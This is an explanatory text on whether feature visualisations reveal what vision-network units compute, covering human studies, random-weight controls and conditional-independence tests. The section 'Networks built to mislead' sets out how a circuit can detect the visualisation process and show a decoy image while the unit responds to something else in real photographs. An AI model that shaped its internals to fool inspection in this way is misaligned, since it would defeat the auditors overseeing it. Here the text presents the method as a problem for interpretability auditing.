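In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again used the task with two different photographs, this time to test 767 units in nine networks. Natural images helped more than synthetic ones in every network. These tests used the photographs that excited each unit most and least. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply with natural images and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. Knowing what excites a unit most therefore seems to reveal little about its response to images that excite it strongly but not maximally.

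Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants in this task can sometimes answer by elimination, because they also see the images that excite a unit least. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50, down from 83%, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, down from 80%. After subtracting these baselines, they conclude that the transformer was easier to interpret, which reverses the order of the raw scores. The different baselines do make the raw scores hard to compare, but the reversal depends on correcting for them by subtraction. As a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, the gain is about 57% for both networks.

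One study used tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The features came from applying sparse autoencoders to six vision transformers. These autoencoders re-express a layer's outputs as combinations of many features, with only a few active at once. On a scale where 50 is chance, median scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86. DINOv2 had the lowest score, yet participants were most confident about their descriptions of its features, which shows that confidence is a poor measure of understanding. Because participants saw synthetic images, photographs and heatmaps together, the study doesn't show what the synthetic images contributed.

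Newer methods of making synthetic images have had better results. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the task with covered squares in which 174 participants saw images from MACO, images from other methods, or no images. The choice of visualisation significantly affected how often they were right. But the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a known class, so the result may not extend to hidden units. In a study with 58 participants, people found images from *VITAL* (2025) easier to match to words and photographs than MACO's.

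*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a blinded comparison in which four people and two AI models rated images for 100 features. Its method scored higher than MACO, but the raters judged how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning. A method that drew a perfect dog for every unit would score well even if the units didn't respond to dogs. Predicting a unit's response to new images is a harder and more informative test.

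### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network can give almost the same predictions as before while its visualisations show something unrelated. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1. In one example, F is an existing unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to donuts. A separate classifier gives E = 1 for a natural image and E = 0 for an image from the visualisation process. With a large constant k, the new unit A computes

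A = max(D − kE, 0) + max(F − k(1 − E), 0).

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1. Then E = 1, the first term is 0, and A = 8. During activation maximisation, E = 0, so the second term is 0 and A = D. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces an image of a donut, although A responds to feathers in photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the whole last layer in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

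The researchers also manipulated a ResNet-50 without using a classifier. Synthetic images usually excite units much more than photographs do, so they added filters that respond only to such extreme activations. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change. These manipulations matter to an auditor who doesn't trust the network's supplier, but they don't show that visualisations of ordinary networks are misleading in the same way.

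Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary InceptionV1 processes synthetic and natural images of the same class. They correlated the activations in each layer and scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane. The score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

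The conclusion that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images is best supported for the middle layers. In the earliest layers, the activations for two cat photographs are probably little more alike than those for a cat and an airplane, so there is hardly any similarity for a synthetic cat to reproduce. The test covers only output units and one visualisation method, but the photographs of other classes provide a useful null condition.

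Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the location and size of a unit's minimum and maximum guarantees no better prediction of its response to other inputs than guessing the midpoint. For example, between x = 0 and x = 1, the functions x¹⁰ and x^0.1 both rise from a minimum of 0 to a maximum of 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. This is a worst-case result, so trained units may well be more predictable, but showing that requires testing them on other images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it.

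### Pictures from random weights

Activation maximisation can produce a picture from an untrained unit too, so a picture by itself doesn't show that the network has learned anything. The unit in the three-pixel example would give the same black-to-white edge whether its weights came from training or from a random draw.

In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to reconstruct photographs from the feature maps of VGG16. Reconstruction worked better when VGG16 had random weights than when it had been trained on ImageNet, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. Training had apparently caused VGG16 to discard details that didn't help with classification. Even when neither network had been trained, the outlines of a cat remained visible in reconstructions from the first three of VGG16's five blocks.

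Reconstruction starts from the feature maps of a particular photograph, so these results don't show what activation maximisation would produce from the same random network. They do show that a recognisable picture doesn't prove a network has learned features. As a null condition, researchers could repeat the covered-squares task using visualisations from an untrained copy of InceptionV1. If people also gained 7 points from those, the benefit would not depend on what the network had learned.

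### The position of a beak

Suppose researchers want to know whether a bird classifier uses the position of the beak relative to the eye. They could begin by visualising a unit that strongly affects the score for one species. The image might show a head with the beak in its usual place, or a jumble of beaks and eyes.

A feature visualisation that shows a normal bird's head would not establish whether the unit depends on how the parts are arranged. One possible unit adds 1 for a beak and 1 for an eye, wherever they are. Another gives 2 if the beak is in its usual place relative to the eye and 0 otherwise. A normal head gives both units their maximum activation of 2, so either could produce the same visualisation. Photographs from the dataset have the same limitation, because nearly all real birds have their beaks in the usual place. A visualisation with jumbled parts would be more informative,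 since it would show that this unit can respond strongly without the normal arrangement, but another unit might still depend on it.

Shuffling patches or feature maps would separate the beak from the eye in many images, but it would also move the wings and everything else. So neither a fall in accuracy nor steady accuracy would show whether the beak matters to the network.

A more specific test would move only the beak to a random place near the head and fill the gap with feathers. As a control, the researchers could move an equally large patch of plumage the same distance. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70% when they moved the beak but only to 85% in the control, the editing alone would probably not explain the whole drop. This would be good evidence that the network uses the beak's position, as long as the moved beak doesn't cover another important marking. The researchers could design this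 test only because they already suspected that the beak mattered.

### Testing a named feature without changing the image

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a method between inspecting pictures and altering images. Researchers measure a feature X in many images, such as the distance from beak to eye relative to the size of the head. They then test whether X and the network's prediction P are independent once the true class GT is known:

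X ⊥ P | GT.

Reimers and colleagues call a feature relevant if it and the network's scores are dependent when the true class is held constant. The class has to be held constant because a species with long beaks may also have yellow feathers. If a network recognises that species by colour, its scores will correlate with beak length across species, but not necessarily among birds of the same species. Shuffling the beak measurements within each species would give a suitable null condition, as shuffling diagnoses within age and sex groups did in the Parkinson's study. Reimers and colleagues used other tests of conditional independence.

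The first test of the method used a small convolutional network that had to distinguish a box from a cross. Seven patterns occurred only in the box, and the network's single filter could detect just one of them. All seven correlated almost perfectly with the output. Given the true class, only the pattern that matched the filter still depended on the output. The p-values for the other six were between 0.384 and 0.980.

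On COCO photographs of everyday objects, an object's vertical position was relevant to one classifier's score for 51 of 80 classes and its horizontal position for 10. The classifier had trained on randomly mirrored images, which would explain the difference. The readout experiments showed that networks can encode absolute position, and this result suggests that position may also affect their predictions. But the test alone can't show that position is the cause, because objects higher in a photograph are often further away and therefore smaller, and size was relevant for 73 classes.

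The test can also miss a feature that the network uses. In 120 photographs of two sparrow species, it found no relevance for the area or colour of the yellow patches near the eyes or the white throat markings, though people use these to tell the species apart. Reimers and colleagues conclude that the classifier doesn't use them, but a non-significant result from so few photographs is weak evidence for that, especially if the markings vary little within each species. The test could also miss a network's reliance on beak position if every bird of a species has its beak in nearly the same place, because the photographs would contain little variation to test. Moving the beak creates that variation.

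### Comparing the methods

| | Visualisation | Patch or feature shuffle | Reimers's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | One unit | The learned mapping, over many images | The learned mapping, over many images |
| Who or what judges | A person looking at pictures | A change in accuracy | A test of independence |
| Null condition | Usually none | Shuffled images or features | Independence within each class |
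| What to choose in advance | A unit | A relationship to break | A feature to measure |
| What it could show about the beak | Whether beaks and eyes appear in the picture | Whether arrangement matters | Whether scores vary with beak position within a species |

Human judgement makes visualisations less reliable. In the experiment with covered squares, agreement between two people averaged only 0.14 for synthetic images and 0.33 for natural images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) offer an automated score that correlates well with human results, so researchers can test many more units. But it estimates how easily people can interpret a unit, not whether a particular interpretation is correct. Shuffles also involve judgement, since the patch size and scoring rule can change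 the result, but two researchers who make the same choices should get nearly the same number.

Visualisations have an advantage when nobody knows which feature to test. One of the easiest units in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black. A researcher who studied only spatial arrangement would probably never have tested for this. A joint shuffle would not reveal it either, because the shuffle keeps the features at each position together. Once researchers have noticed the combination in a picture, they can change one of the two colours in new photographs and measure the unit's response, using an equally large change to other colours as the control. The new photographs should exclude those that suggested the idea, which were chosen because they excite the unit.
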